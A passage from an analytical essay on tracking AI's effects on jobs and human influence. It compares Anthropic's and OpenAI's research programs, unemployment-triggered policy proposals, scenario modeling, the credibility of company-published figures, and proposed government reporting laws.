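Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, so Jedlička's criticism is somewhat too strong. They ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and answer "not necessarily". AI surveillance, for example, could help a state stop protests before they spread. But Kulveit and colleagues also believe people can still intervene. They and Jedlička disagree largely about how long people would remain able to push back, which neither paper measures.

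Jedlička accepts that some paths could end in disempowerment, and that the process could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it. He wants researchers to consider a wider range of futures, and he doesn't estimate how likely each one is.

Kulveit and colleagues assume that today's institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want, but political scientists disagree about how much ordinary voters influence policy even now. If voters turned out to have little influence in 2035, researchers couldn't tell whether AI had reduced it without knowing how much voters had in 2026. This is a reason to start measuring political influence soon, whichever side is right about the future.

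If the critics are right, a focus on jobs may be about the right scope. Jedlička doesn't draw this conclusion, but there is a reasonable argument for it. If voters, unions and courts keep their ability to correct institutions that stop serving people, the main economic harm from AI would be the familiar one of lost work and income, which democratic governments have dealt with many times. Job figures would also help people press for those corrections, because it is easier to organize around a loss they can see.

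However, Jedlička's argument only partly supports a narrow focus on jobs. He thinks public reaction depends less on whether AI caused a layoff than on whom people blame for it. Tracking based on this view would also cover public opinion, strikes and union contracts in different countries, as well as employment. He also expects conflict over AI companions and caregivers, which job figures would not capture.

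Researchers could use strikes to test who is right, by comparing disputes over AI in occupations where people automate a lot of work with disputes in occupations where they automate little. If workers in the first group won concessions less often as automation grew, while those in the second kept winning them, this would support Kulveit and colleagues' view that people lose leverage as others need their work less. If both groups did equally well, it would support Jedlička. Disputes over AI are still rare, and unions avoid strikes they expect to lose, so the comparison would need many years of data and a record of the disputes that never led to a strike.

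## Do the company programs tie their findings to any response?

Workers who strike over AI are responding to a change they can already see. An early-warning indicator should prompt a response sooner, so someone has to decide in advance which reading calls for which action and who will take it. Besides publishing data, Anthropic and OpenAI both fund research on remedies, and in 2026 both proposed policies for governments to adopt if AI disrupts work.

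### What the Economic Futures Program asks

Anthropic's Economic Futures program began in June 2025 with research and discussion. It offered researchers grants of up to $50,000, along with $5,000 of credit for using Claude and advice on analyzing the Economic Index data. Anthropic also offered resources to independent research institutions that partnered with it, and promised to expand the index so that researchers could follow AI use over time. To gather policy ideas, it scheduled symposia with Georgetown University in Washington for September 2025 and with the London School of Economics in London for November. Applicants to the symposia wrote short briefs on ideas that a government or organization could adopt within 18 months.

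Anthropic grouped the program's research questions under twelve headings. Most of the questions are about jobs, productivity, taxes and retraining, and several are about how to speed up the adoption of AI. None is about whether people are losing influence over companies, culture or the state. Even the questions under the broad heading "Managing AI's societal impacts" are about supporting entrepreneurs and adjusting the safety net.

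Two other questions that Anthropic asks come closer. One is whether individuals are using AI to compete with larger organizations, which is about how economic power is divided among people. The other is how governments can stay solvent as AI changes the relative productivity of capital and labor. One possible answer is to replace income taxes with taxes on AI profits, but that could weaken citizens' influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues fear.

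### From measuring effects to testing remedies

In June 2026 Anthropic committed far more money, announcing a $200 million Economic Futures Research Fund and a $150 million national fellowship program in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Gamboa (2026) reported in *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* that the fellowship will place 1,000 coaches with nonprofits. The fellowship gives people early in their careers paid work and spreads the use of AI, but it doesn't depend on any measurement of the economy.

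The 2025 grants mostly paid for studies of what AI was doing to the economy, whereas the research fund will test what could be done about it. According to Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), most projects will cost $5 million to $30 million, and the fund won't directly support anything below $1 million. Anthropic had found it hard to manage many small grants. At $5 million to $30 million each, $200 million would pay for about 7 to 40 projects.

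The agenda has five priorities: AI in the workplace, retraining, income support, giving workers a stake in AI's growth, and public investment. One suggested project is a "fire drill", in which a state would rapidly expand selected job programs to find out how they would perform in a major disruption. The drill would test capacity that better data can't provide, since a government could receive a perfect warning and still have no program that works at the necessary size.

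The fund also comes closer to studying influence than the 2025 questions did. Anthropic suggests experiments that compare AI systems designed with workers to systems that managers impose. It wants long trials of an unconditional income large enough to live on, which would record civic participation as well as spending and health.

If such a trial found that people who stopped working still voted and went to council meetings as often as before, that would count against the idea that people withdraw from public life when they lose their jobs. But it wouldn't show whether a government that no longer needed their work would still listen to them, because the recipients would live under a government that still relied on everyone else's taxes.

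### Three levels of unemployment

The policies the fund will test come largely from the Economic Policy Framework, which Anthropic (2026) published in June. The framework proposes responses for the United States at three levels of disruption and uses the unemployment rate as the "primary trigger", because people understand it and the government measures it regularly. Anthropic mostly refers to policymakers in general, so the last column of this table is partly inferred from who controls each kind of program.

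| Unemployment | Main proposals | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% (Tier 1) | Investment accounts for all Americans, extra pay for displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs, training grants, easier licensing, tax credits for firms that keep workers | Congress, states, employers |
| About 10% (Tier 2) | Longer unemployment benefits, help for the hardest-hit industries, payments to people whose benefits have run out, rules and incentives to slow displacement | Congress, states, regulators, all firms covered by the rules |
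| Above historical peaks (Tier 3) | Long-term income support, more public jobs in areas such as care and teaching; possibly new taxes, a basic income or a public fund that owns shares in AI | Mainly Congress |

The investment accounts don't really need an indicator. The federal government already opens accounts for children at birth, and Anthropic would extend them to all working-age adults and let the accounts hold shares in AI companies. Anthropic argues that the accounts must start before any disruption is visible, because investments take years to grow.

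The link between a statistic and a response is clearest in unemployment insurance. Since 1970, a federal program called Extended Benefits has lengthened payments in states with high unemployment. Its triggers can take effect late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Anthropic suggests making the extension automatic and uniform across states, so that when a statistic crossed a set level, state agencies would pay people for longer without a new vote. Payments could still be delayed, because many states' outdated computer systems took months to put emergency extensions into effect during the pandemic.

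The proposal to slow displacement matters more for gradual disempowerment, because it would affect how fast AI replaces people instead of only compensating them afterwards. Anthropic says it would support rules and incentives for firms to manage the pace if disruption exceeds the economy's ability to adapt. These would have to apply to all firms, since a firm that slows down alone "simply cedes the market to those that do not." This is the structural risk problem that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described, and a rule for all firms is a sensible answer to it. But Anthropic doesn't say what the rules would require, who would enforce them or how quickly they would take effect.

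Ten percent unemployment is also a late point to start writing such rules. Anthropic expects that by then disruption will be "a fact of life for tens of millions of American families". A legislature that needed two years to agree on a law would have to start well before that, while unemployment still looked fairly normal.

The unemployment rate also doesn't show why people are out of work. It reached 10% in October 2009 because of a financial crisis, not AI. This hardly matters for income support, because someone who has lost a job needs money whatever the reason. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* describes a paper by Will Raderman and Alex Mechanick, who argue for expanding programs that help all workers, not just those who can prove that AI took their jobs. But a rule that slowed the use of AI during an ordinary recession could do harm without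 bringing back any jobs, so this part of the framework needs evidence about causes that the trigger doesn't provide.

The right response also depends on whether the disruption is temporary. Anthropic warns that some measures that help in a short shock could make a lasting one worse, because they tie people's income to jobs that may not return. A 10% unemployment rate would not show, early on, which kind of shock had begun.

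The highest level is also vague, because the framework doesn't specify whether it refers to the American unemployment peak of nearly 15% in April 2020 or the peak of about 25% during the Great Depression. The response is least settled at this level, where the harm would be greatest, because Anthropic isn't yet ready to recommend specific taxes or ways of redistributing income.

### What the scenario model implies for the trigger

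Three months after the framework, Anthropic's economists released a model that can be used to check how the trigger would behave. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) estimates how different rates of AI progress would affect the American economy by 2030. It doesn't assign probabilities to its scenarios.

The model treats every job as a bundle of tasks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model for the public, gives the example of a nurse. AI might take over charting her patients' vital signs and help her draft discharge instructions. She would still bathe patients herself, and she might get new work, such as checking how well an AI system decides which patients to see first.

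Users of the interactive version set five inputs:

- how many tasks AI can do
- how much of that work people actually use it for
- how much AI does by itself rather than with a person
- how much more productive it makes the work
- how long displaced workers need to find a job in a new occupation

In the "extreme" scenario, AI can do 50% of tasks by 2030 and people use it for 60% of those, so it is involved in 30% of all work (50% × 60%). It does 90% of that by itself, so 27% of all work passes from people to AI. The same calculation gives 9% in the "substantial" scenario and 2% in the "modest" one.

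Korinek and colleagues use Anthropic's usage data to help set the starting point for their scenarios. They average observed exposure over all occupations to estimate that AI could affect 14% of tasks in mid-2026, and they use the automation shares as a guide to how much AI does by itself. The modest scenario keeps the automation share at the Claude.ai level of about half until 2030. The extreme scenario uses a share of 90% to describe a world in which people mostly use agents.

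The table shows the results for 2030. Knowledge workers are people in management, professional, sales and office jobs, who make up 62% of the workforce. The model compares wages with what they would have been without AI.

| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Knowledge workers' wages | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
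| Other workers' wages | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, knowledge workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

With slow growth, AI barely affects wages or unemployment. With very fast growth, nearly one in five knowledge workers is unemployed, while electricians and other workers whom AI doesn't replace earn about a third more than they otherwise would. Total labor income hardly changes, because workers receive 45% of an economy that is 32% larger, instead of 60% of the original one. All of the extra output goes to the owners of capital.

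In the substantial scenario, the labor share falls by about four percentage points in four years, almost as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980. Unemployment is only 4.6%, so Anthropic's framework would still be at its lowest level. The investment accounts proposed for that level would give workers some of the income that moves to capital, but the accounts would have had little time to grow by 2030. In the extreme scenario, the labor share falls by about fifteen points and unemployment is 11.9%. This would activate the second level but not the third, if the third requires unemployment above its 2020 peak.

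A variation of the model poses an even bigger problem for the trigger. Korinek and colleagues normally assume that employers are slow to cut pay, so some workers lose their jobs instead. When they let wages adjust immediately in the extreme scenario, knowledge workers' pay falls 42% below what it would be without AI, but overall unemployment is 3.1%, lower than without AI. Average pay is still slightly higher than without AI because other workers earn much more. Someone watching only unemployment and average wages would think the labor market was healthy and miss the fall in knowledge workers' pay.

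Real wages don't adjust that quickly, so this is a limiting case rather than a forecast. But it shows that the harm can appear as lower pay or as lost jobs, and unemployment reflects only the lost jobs. Anthropic recognizes this problem in its framework and recommends that governments also watch wages, underemployment, the labor share and the number of people in the workforce. However, it doesn't set a threshold for any of these measures, so none of them would trigger a response.

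A second trigger based on the labor share would be a clear improvement. Congress could decide in advance, for example, that a fall of two percentage points within two years would activate the second level even if unemployment were low. The trigger would have to use an average over several quarters, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics often revises its figures.

There may not be much time to set this up. Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could reveal which scenario the economy is following, though other economic shocks could hide the early signs.

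### What the model leaves out

The only institutional change in the model is the division of income between labor and capital. It doesn't include who owns the capital or who decides how to use it. In the extreme scenario, the model would give the same GDP, wages and unemployment whether millions of people owned the data centers through their pensions and elected directors who decided what to build, or a few investors owned everything and left all the decisions to AI systems.

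Korinek and colleagues say that they leave out politics and catastrophic risks. They calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare, would protect knowledge workers' income in the extreme scenario. They note that transfers of this size in response to technological change have no precedent, and that the institutions that could bring about shared prosperity are "beyond our framework". Kulveit and colleagues mainly ask whether people could still make a government pay for such a transfer, and a model without politics can't be used to answer that. The model also leaves out culture, such as what people read or whom they turn to for advice.

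The input for how much AI does by itself affects only how much work passes from labor to capital, so it doesn't measure AI's influence. If AI chose a company's strategy or entered its invoices, either would count in the model only as an automated task with a certain value.

The model also leaves out policy responses. Anthropic plans to use it to choose which research to fund and which policies to propose, but nobody can yet use it to compare an economy that adopts the framework's proposals with one that doesn't. Some economists who reviewed an early draft doubted that the jobs most exposed to AI would shrink at all, and others thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Anthropic acknowledges these as open problems.

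### OpenAI's research and policy proposals

OpenAI also began with research. In July 2025, it announced that Ronnie Chatterji would work for 12 months with Jason Furman of Harvard and Michael Strain of Georgetown and the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. They were to develop a research agenda and metrics for AI's effect on jobs. The 12 months have passed, and the three economists do not seem to have published a joint report.

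OpenAI's own team has published a good deal since then, including Signals and the studies of Codex. In April 2026, OpenAI released its AI Jobs Transition Framework, which combines what AI can do, where people remain essential, how demand responds to lower prices and how people already use ChatGPT. It is meant to distinguish jobs that may face pressure first from those that employers may redesign or expand. In June, OpenAI (2026) launched the Economic Research Exchange, through which outside researchers can work with its economists and data.

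OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”* describes the purpose of the company's economists as making the transition to an AI economy "more legible", so that others can make better choices. This is a reasonable role for a research team, but it leaves the response to them.

OpenAI made its own suggestions for that response in April 2026, in the 13-page document *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The company describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026), they include taxes on automated labor, trials of a 32-hour week, and a national fund that would invest in AI and other businesses and pay returns to all citizens.

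The idea closest to an early-warning system is a safety net that expands by itself. Unemployment payments and wage insurance would increase when measures of displacement caused by AI passed preset thresholds, and shrink again once conditions stabilized. Its advantage over Anthropic's tiers is that the whole response would be automatic. But it requires measuring how many jobs AI has displaced, and even the payroll studies haven't established how much of the fall in young workers' employment AI caused.

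OpenAI's summary of the document, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, refers to "defined thresholds" but gives no numbers. Researchers are now working on this. OpenAI awarded grants to 14 outside projects in August, according to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). One will support a commission that plans to connect observable signs of disruption with policies for low, moderate and high disruption. Another will design a "livelihood insurance" that pays out after broad changes in an occupation. This could help workers whose losses wouldn't show up in a national unemployment rate, such as translators who lose their work while the rest of the economy does well.

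These grants total $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credit for OpenAI's models, far less than Anthropic's fund. The projects run for six months and report in 2027. They can produce a good design for a trigger, but a government would still have to adopt it. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) called many of OpenAI's proposals politically unrealistic unless AI causes severe disruption. If that is right, the safety net might become law only after the harm its triggers were supposed to detect.

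OpenAI's proposals pay more attention to influence than Anthropic's economic framework does. OpenAI suggests giving workers a formal say in how employers use AI, letting a representative public take part in decisions about how AI systems behave, and setting legal limits on how governments use AI. It is also funding Yonsei University in South Korea to test whether AI can help assess how well the National Assembly oversees the government. Kulveit and colleagues ask for similar measures of how well democratic institutions still work. The pilot is small and covers only one country, but repeating it every year could show whether legislators were becoming less effective.

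In an earlier proposal, OpenAI (2025) wrote that people should "stay responsible for important and consequential decisions." This goal concerns influence rather than jobs, and neither the asking and doing labels nor the token counts that OpenAI publishes would show whether it was being met.

### Who has to act when a number changes?

A working response needs an indicator, a threshold, somebody who acts and something for them to do. The table compares the two companies' economic proposals on these four points.

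| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Unemployment, with other signals to watch | Displacement caused by AI, with no settled measure |
| Threshold | About 5%, about 10% and above historical peaks | Set in advance, without figures in its summary |
| Who acts | Mainly governments, then firms that must follow their rules | Governments |
| Action | Income support, retraining, eventually rules on the pace of displacement | Benefits that rise and fall automatically |
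| What the company must do when the threshold is crossed | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |

Neither company uses its own usage data to trigger a response. Anthropic can detect a change in how people use Claude within days, yet its policy responses depend on an official statistic that changes only after people have lost their jobs. To connect usage data to policy responses, Anthropic proposes a small government unit that would track AI through the economy and flag early signals. It also wants the law to require AI companies, including itself, to report how people use their systems. If Congress created that unit, someone would be responsible for using the data, which is now one of many sources that legislators may or may not read.

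Both companies' safety frameworks impose duties on the company when one of its models reaches a set level of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon. Neither company's economic proposals attach a comparable duty to any level of unemployment, wages or automation.

Neither company appears to have committed elsewhere to changing what it deploys in response to economic measurements. Anthropic says more broadly that it is willing to pay what it calls its fair share of taxes and to help fund the responses it recommends, and it encourages its customers to retrain workers instead of dismissing them. But it also writes that voluntary action "isn't a substitute" for government rules that hold companies to the same standard.

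The risk of losing customers to competitors is a convincing reason for a company not to slow down alone, but it doesn't explain why companies haven't made smaller commitments. Anthropic could promise that if automated use of Claude for an occupation's tasks doubled within six months, it would report this to the Bureau of Labor Statistics within two weeks and ask its largest customers whether they had stopped hiring for that work. Anthropic would be unlikely to lose much business by doing this.

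Anthropic or OpenAI could also promise to delay new agents for the affected work if their main competitors accepted the same rule. An agreement between competitors to limit what they sell could violate antitrust law, so a government would probably have to approve it. But if the companies published their terms now, legislators would have a specific proposal to consider before unemployment reached 10%.

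## Can the public rely on figures that AI companies choose to publish?

If a company promised to delay a product once automated use passed a set level, it would have a reason to prefer measures that stay below that level. Anthropic and OpenAI already face a milder version of this problem, because they decide what to study and release, and the results affect how customers, investors and legislators see them. In December 2025, WIRED reported that some people familiar with OpenAI's economic research thought the company's interest in how it is seen was shaping that research.

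### The dispute over OpenAI's research

WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms, such as lost jobs. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* cites four unnamed sources who said that at least two members of the economic research team had quit in frustration. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025).

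Shortly after Cunningham left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, responded in an internal memo that OpenAI should "build solutions" as well as publish research on hard subjects. He wasn't against discussing those subjects, but he wrote that because OpenAI brings AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes." OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Ronnie Chatterji as chief economist, and that the team studies disruption as well as benefits.

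Kwon may have meant that a company should help fix the problems it causes. But if managers required a solution before publishing, researchers would have the most trouble publishing on problems that nobody knows how to solve, such as gradual disempowerment.

Cunningham knew the team's work well, having been the second-named author of the 2025 study of ChatGPT use. He now works on evaluation methods at METR. However, none of these accounts of WIRED's story identifies a study that OpenAI held back, and most of the sources are anonymous.

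Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, had made a similar complaint a year earlier. He wrote that so many people reviewed OpenAI's publications, from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. This suggests that heavy review can discourage research even if nobody sets out to hide a result. When Brundage left in October 2024, OpenAI disbanded his team and moved the team's economic researchers under the new chief economist, Fortune (2024) reported.

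The team's place in the company may add to the pressure. Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer and a former Clinton aide known for damage control, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. That doesn't show that Lehane changed anything, but economists whose budget depends on a political department may drop an awkward question without being asked to.

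Another researcher, Zoë Hitzig, resigned in February 2026 because OpenAI had introduced ads in ChatGPT. She also doubted that the company still wanted to address some of AI's larger effects on society, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). Her departure only weakly supports WIRED's account, since her main objection was to the ads.

OpenAI has since published work on the subject it allegedly avoided. *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) sorts 921 occupations, covering 148 million American jobs, partly by their risk of automation. A company determined to hide job losses would be unlikely to choose this topic. In August, Chatterji said his team of about a dozen people is expected to find important problems itself rather than follow a set agenda, according to Mint's *OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, highlights the skill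 set needed*. He was describing the job to possible recruits, so he had a reason to emphasize this freedom. The public evidence justifies concern about which findings OpenAI chooses to publish, but it doesn't show that the company falsified any.

### How accurate figures can still mislead

A company's choice of which studies to publish can mislead the public even if every study is sound. Suppose a team completes 20 sound studies, ten with good news about jobs and ten with bad news. If the company publishes nine of the studies with good news and three of those with bad news, three quarters of the published studies report good news. An outsider who rechecked all twelve would find no mistakes.

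A company can have the same effect earlier, by choosing which questions to study. Chatterji's team focuses on AI's current effect on jobs, how businesses adopt it and reorganize, and what more advanced AI could do to the economy. These are sensible priorities, but a team could cover all of them without checking how often managers overrule an AI system.

A company's published figures also depend on whom it chooses to study. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) examines people who use AI for tasks outside their usual occupation, and suggests that their jobs could broaden as a result. If a florist starts reconciling her own accounts with Claude, her job broadens, but her bookkeeper may lose a client. A study of people like the florist would not capture that lost work unless it also followed bookkeepers.

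Companies also choose which of their results to emphasize. Route Fifty's *OpenAI researchers see current chatbot use supporting — not replacing — workers* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Chatterji presented OpenAI's usage study as evidence that ChatGPT mostly supports people's decisions, and so enhances jobs instead of replacing them. In the study, requests for information or advice ("asking") did outnumber requests to complete tasks ("doing") across all messages, but doing was more common in work messages, which are the ones relevant to jobs.

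A reassuring claim from a company can be right. According to The Standard's *OpenAI economist avers AI does not replace human labour*, Chatterji said at a European Central Bank forum that early fears of job losses had not come true, and gave software development as an example. Liya Palagashvili of Mercatus, a think tank at George Mason University, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2026 that she saw no broad loss of employment from AI so far, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). She did note slower hiring of young workers in exposed fields. Her broad agreement makes Chatterji's claim more credible.

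Finally, a company can choose when to publish. If it has a worrying result in March and a legislature votes in April, releasing the result in May is honest but too late to affect the vote. Statistical agencies avoid suspicion of such delays by announcing release dates in advance. OpenAI's Signals comes out regularly, which offers some protection, whereas Anthropic publishes its index irregularly.

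### Why alarming findings can also be good for business

AI companies can gain from bad news as well as good. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate a large part of white-collar work. David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI, accused the company of "regulatory capture", that is, of frightening governments into adopting rules that suit Anthropic.

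Reports of large economic effects can also help AI companies sell their products. If Anthropic warns that Claude could soon do half the work in an office, the office's owner may see a reason to buy it. OpenAI's claim that AI saves its users 40 to 60 minutes a day similarly advertises a powerful product. Neither company gains much from a finding that customers save little time or stop using the product after a month. Both companies may therefore be biased toward large effects, even when one presents them as a danger and the other as a benefit.

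Anthropic's record is some evidence against the worry that AI companies publish only figures that flatter them. Its economists reported that AI had no clear effect on unemployment, and the company published Claude's own estimate that it completes only 61% of software tasks. People can invent a motive for almost any result, and could say, for example, that the unemployment finding spares Anthropic blame for layoffs. Motives are therefore a poor guide to whether a published finding is true, though they are more useful for working out what a company might leave unpublished.

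### When customers move between companies

Even a company that published everything would have data only on its own customers. Because of this coverage bias, a shift in its figures caused by people switching assistants can be mistaken for a change in the economy.

In this invented example, everyone uses AI equally often. At first, Company A's users are 50 programmers, who delegate 80% of their tasks to AI, and 50 writers, who delegate 40%. Company B has 100 casual users, who delegate 20%. Then 25 of the writers switch from A to B, and nobody changes how they work.

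| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's average | 60% | 67% |
| Company B's average | 20% | 24% |
| Average for all 200 people | 40% | 40% |

If some customers moved from Company A to Company B, and they delegated less than A's other customers but more than B's existing users, the average would rise at both companies. Both would then report a rise in delegation, although there was none overall.

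People often switch between AI companies for reasons that have little to do with work. When ads appeared in ChatGPT, for example, people who disliked them had a reason to try Claude. When many users are switching, agreement between Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures is weaker evidence of a trend. Each company could reduce the problem by also reporting on a fixed group of accounts over time. If switching alone had changed both companies' figures, the customers who stayed with each company would show no change. But a fixed group misses anyone who leaves, and those people may be changing how they work the most.

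### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's public dataset contains only totals, so outside researchers can check the arithmetic or compare the totals with employment records, but they can't check whether Claude labeled a conversation correctly.

Most independent work so far has reused Anthropic's labels instead of reproducing them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues and the Yale Budget Lab both took the labels as given, so if Claude systematically mistakes one kind of work for another, both analyses contain the same error.

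Any reader could see most of the known problems in the published material, such as the reversed labels in Anthropic's hiring chart or the mismatch between OpenAI's Signals and its 2025 study. An error inside the classifier would be much harder to notice from outside.

Anyone can read the public WildChat messages that OpenAI labeled and check the labels. This tests the classifier but not the results for ChatGPT, whose users' messages remain private. Researchers can also download the Signals data and match them to other economic indicators, but the data exclude company accounts, so they don't help anyone check OpenAI's claims about businesses.

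Direct access to company data would allow deeper checks. OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange gives selected researchers this access, and the company says the program supports "bold, independent inquiry". But OpenAI chooses the projects partly by how well they fit its priorities, and each one goes through a review process. OpenAI doesn't specify in its announcement whether it could stop a researcher from publishing an unwelcome result. Several of the program's visiting researchers are still finishing their doctorates and may later want more data or a job from OpenAI.

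The US Census Bureau offers a better model. It lets approved researchers analyze confidential records in secure facilities, and reviews their results to make sure they don't expose a person or business. An AI company could review papers the same way, checking for private information but giving up any right to block a conclusion. It could also register each study before the work begins, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, so that outsiders would know when a result hadn't been published.

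### Surveys of firms

The Census Bureau also asks businesses whether they use AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The survey includes firms that use Gemini, run a free model on their own servers or don't use AI at all, so the bureau can estimate what share of businesses use AI, which no AI company can do. In the example above, a survey of all 200 people would correctly have found no change. But a yes-or-no answer reveals little about delegation. A hotel where one manager drafts emails with ChatGPT counts the same as one where an AI agent buys all the linen.

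A bipartisan Senate bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would add questions to federal surveys about how workplaces use AI and which occupations it affects most. It would also set up a research hub in the Labor Department and encourage companies to share data voluntarily. Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center urged senators to standardize definitions so that results would be comparable. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, label the same dismissal letter differently.

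Palagashvili suggested linking firms' survey answers to their actual hiring and pay. Researchers could then compare two similar accounting firms, one that adopted AI and one that didn't, and see which hired fewer juniors. She also suggested adding occupations to the wage records that employers already file, to show which jobs are growing or shrinking. Because firms choose whether to adopt AI, such comparisons wouldn't show whether AI caused the difference, but they would rely on what firms did rather than on firms' explanations for it.

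### Requiring employers to report job losses

Other proposals would have employers give the reason. The best-known federal one is the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced on November 5, 2025. House members followed with their own version in mid-2026. The act was still a bill on December 3, 2026, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

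The bill would initially cover publicly traded companies and federal agencies, and the Labor Department could add some private companies later. Employers would report within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to Workplace Privacy Report (2025). The department would publish its report and the underlying data within 60 days of the quarter's end, according to the bill's text (U.S. Congress). A layoff on January 2 might not appear until May 30, almost five months later. That is slow for an early warning, but the data would link AI to jobs at identified kinds of employers, which usage data can't do.

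New York's experience suggests that employers may not give the real reason for layoffs. In 2025 the state began asking employers to disclose, on the notices they must file for mass layoffs, whether AI was a reason. Giella reports that no notice has cited AI since. Yet the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 US job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. New York has about 6% of American jobs, so if those cuts were spread evenly, roughly 8,500 would have been there.

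New York's total of zero is hard to explain by small layoffs that don't require a notice, or by cuts that weren't spread evenly. Employers may be telling different audiences different things, since investors may welcome a cut that sounds like progress, while an answer on an official form can invite questions. The 142,393 could therefore be too high and New York's zero too low. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, blames vague rules, and told Newsweek that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts.

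California and Connecticut have also passed laws on the subject. Connecticut's took effect in October 2026. California's takes effect in July 2027 and will require the state to publish a quarterly summary of jobs lost to technology.

New York's legislature passed a more demanding bill, the AI Labor Information Act, in June 2026. It would apply to businesses with more than 50 employees and to all publicly traded ones, according to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). Each year, these businesses would estimate how many people they had displaced or hired because of AI, and how many positions they had left unfilled. They would also describe the tasks AI performs and any human oversight of it.

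The unfilled positions matter because official unemployment figures miss most of them. The question about oversight is even more unusual because it covers control over the work as well as the number of jobs. But a company could answer it with a sentence of reassurance. The penalty for not reporting at all is at most $500 a day, or $182,500 a year, which a large bank could easily afford.

The bill's supporters were still asking Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it in late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). She doesn't appear to have signed it by early December.

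Even an honest employer may not know how many posts it left empty because of AI. Suppose an insurer introduces an AI agent during a year of weak sales, then leaves 40 posts empty. It might report 40 if the law counts posts left empty partly because of AI, but none if the law counts only those left empty entirely because of AI. Palagashvili's suggestion avoids this problem, because the government would record the number of posts and leave researchers to estimate the cause.

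### Pooling several companies' usage data

The Workforce Transparency Act, a Senate bill by Warner and Ted Budd, addresses coverage bias more directly. It would let AI companies and other organizations submit usage data to a public database run by the Labor Department. According to Hampton Roads Messenger's *Warner, Budd Introduce Bill to Study AI Impact, Guide Lawmakers*, the data would include the tasks people use AI for, where they live and how their use changes over time. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all support the bill.

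If all four took part, a writer who moved from ChatGPT to Claude would stay in the combined total, provided the companies used the same definitions and reported how much people use each product. Someone who uses two assistants would still count twice, because each company would have to anonymize and aggregate its data before submitting them. Firms that run free models on their own servers would mostly be missing.

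Participation would also be voluntary, and the government couldn't draw an "adverse inference" about a company that stayed out, according to FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts*. The Labor Department could go to court if a participant knowingly misrepresented its data. That guards against false figures, but a company whose figures were accurate and embarrassing could decline to take part. Congress could prevent this by making participation compulsory for the largest AI companies. Anthropic would have little reason to object, because it already wants the law to require reports on how people use AI systems.
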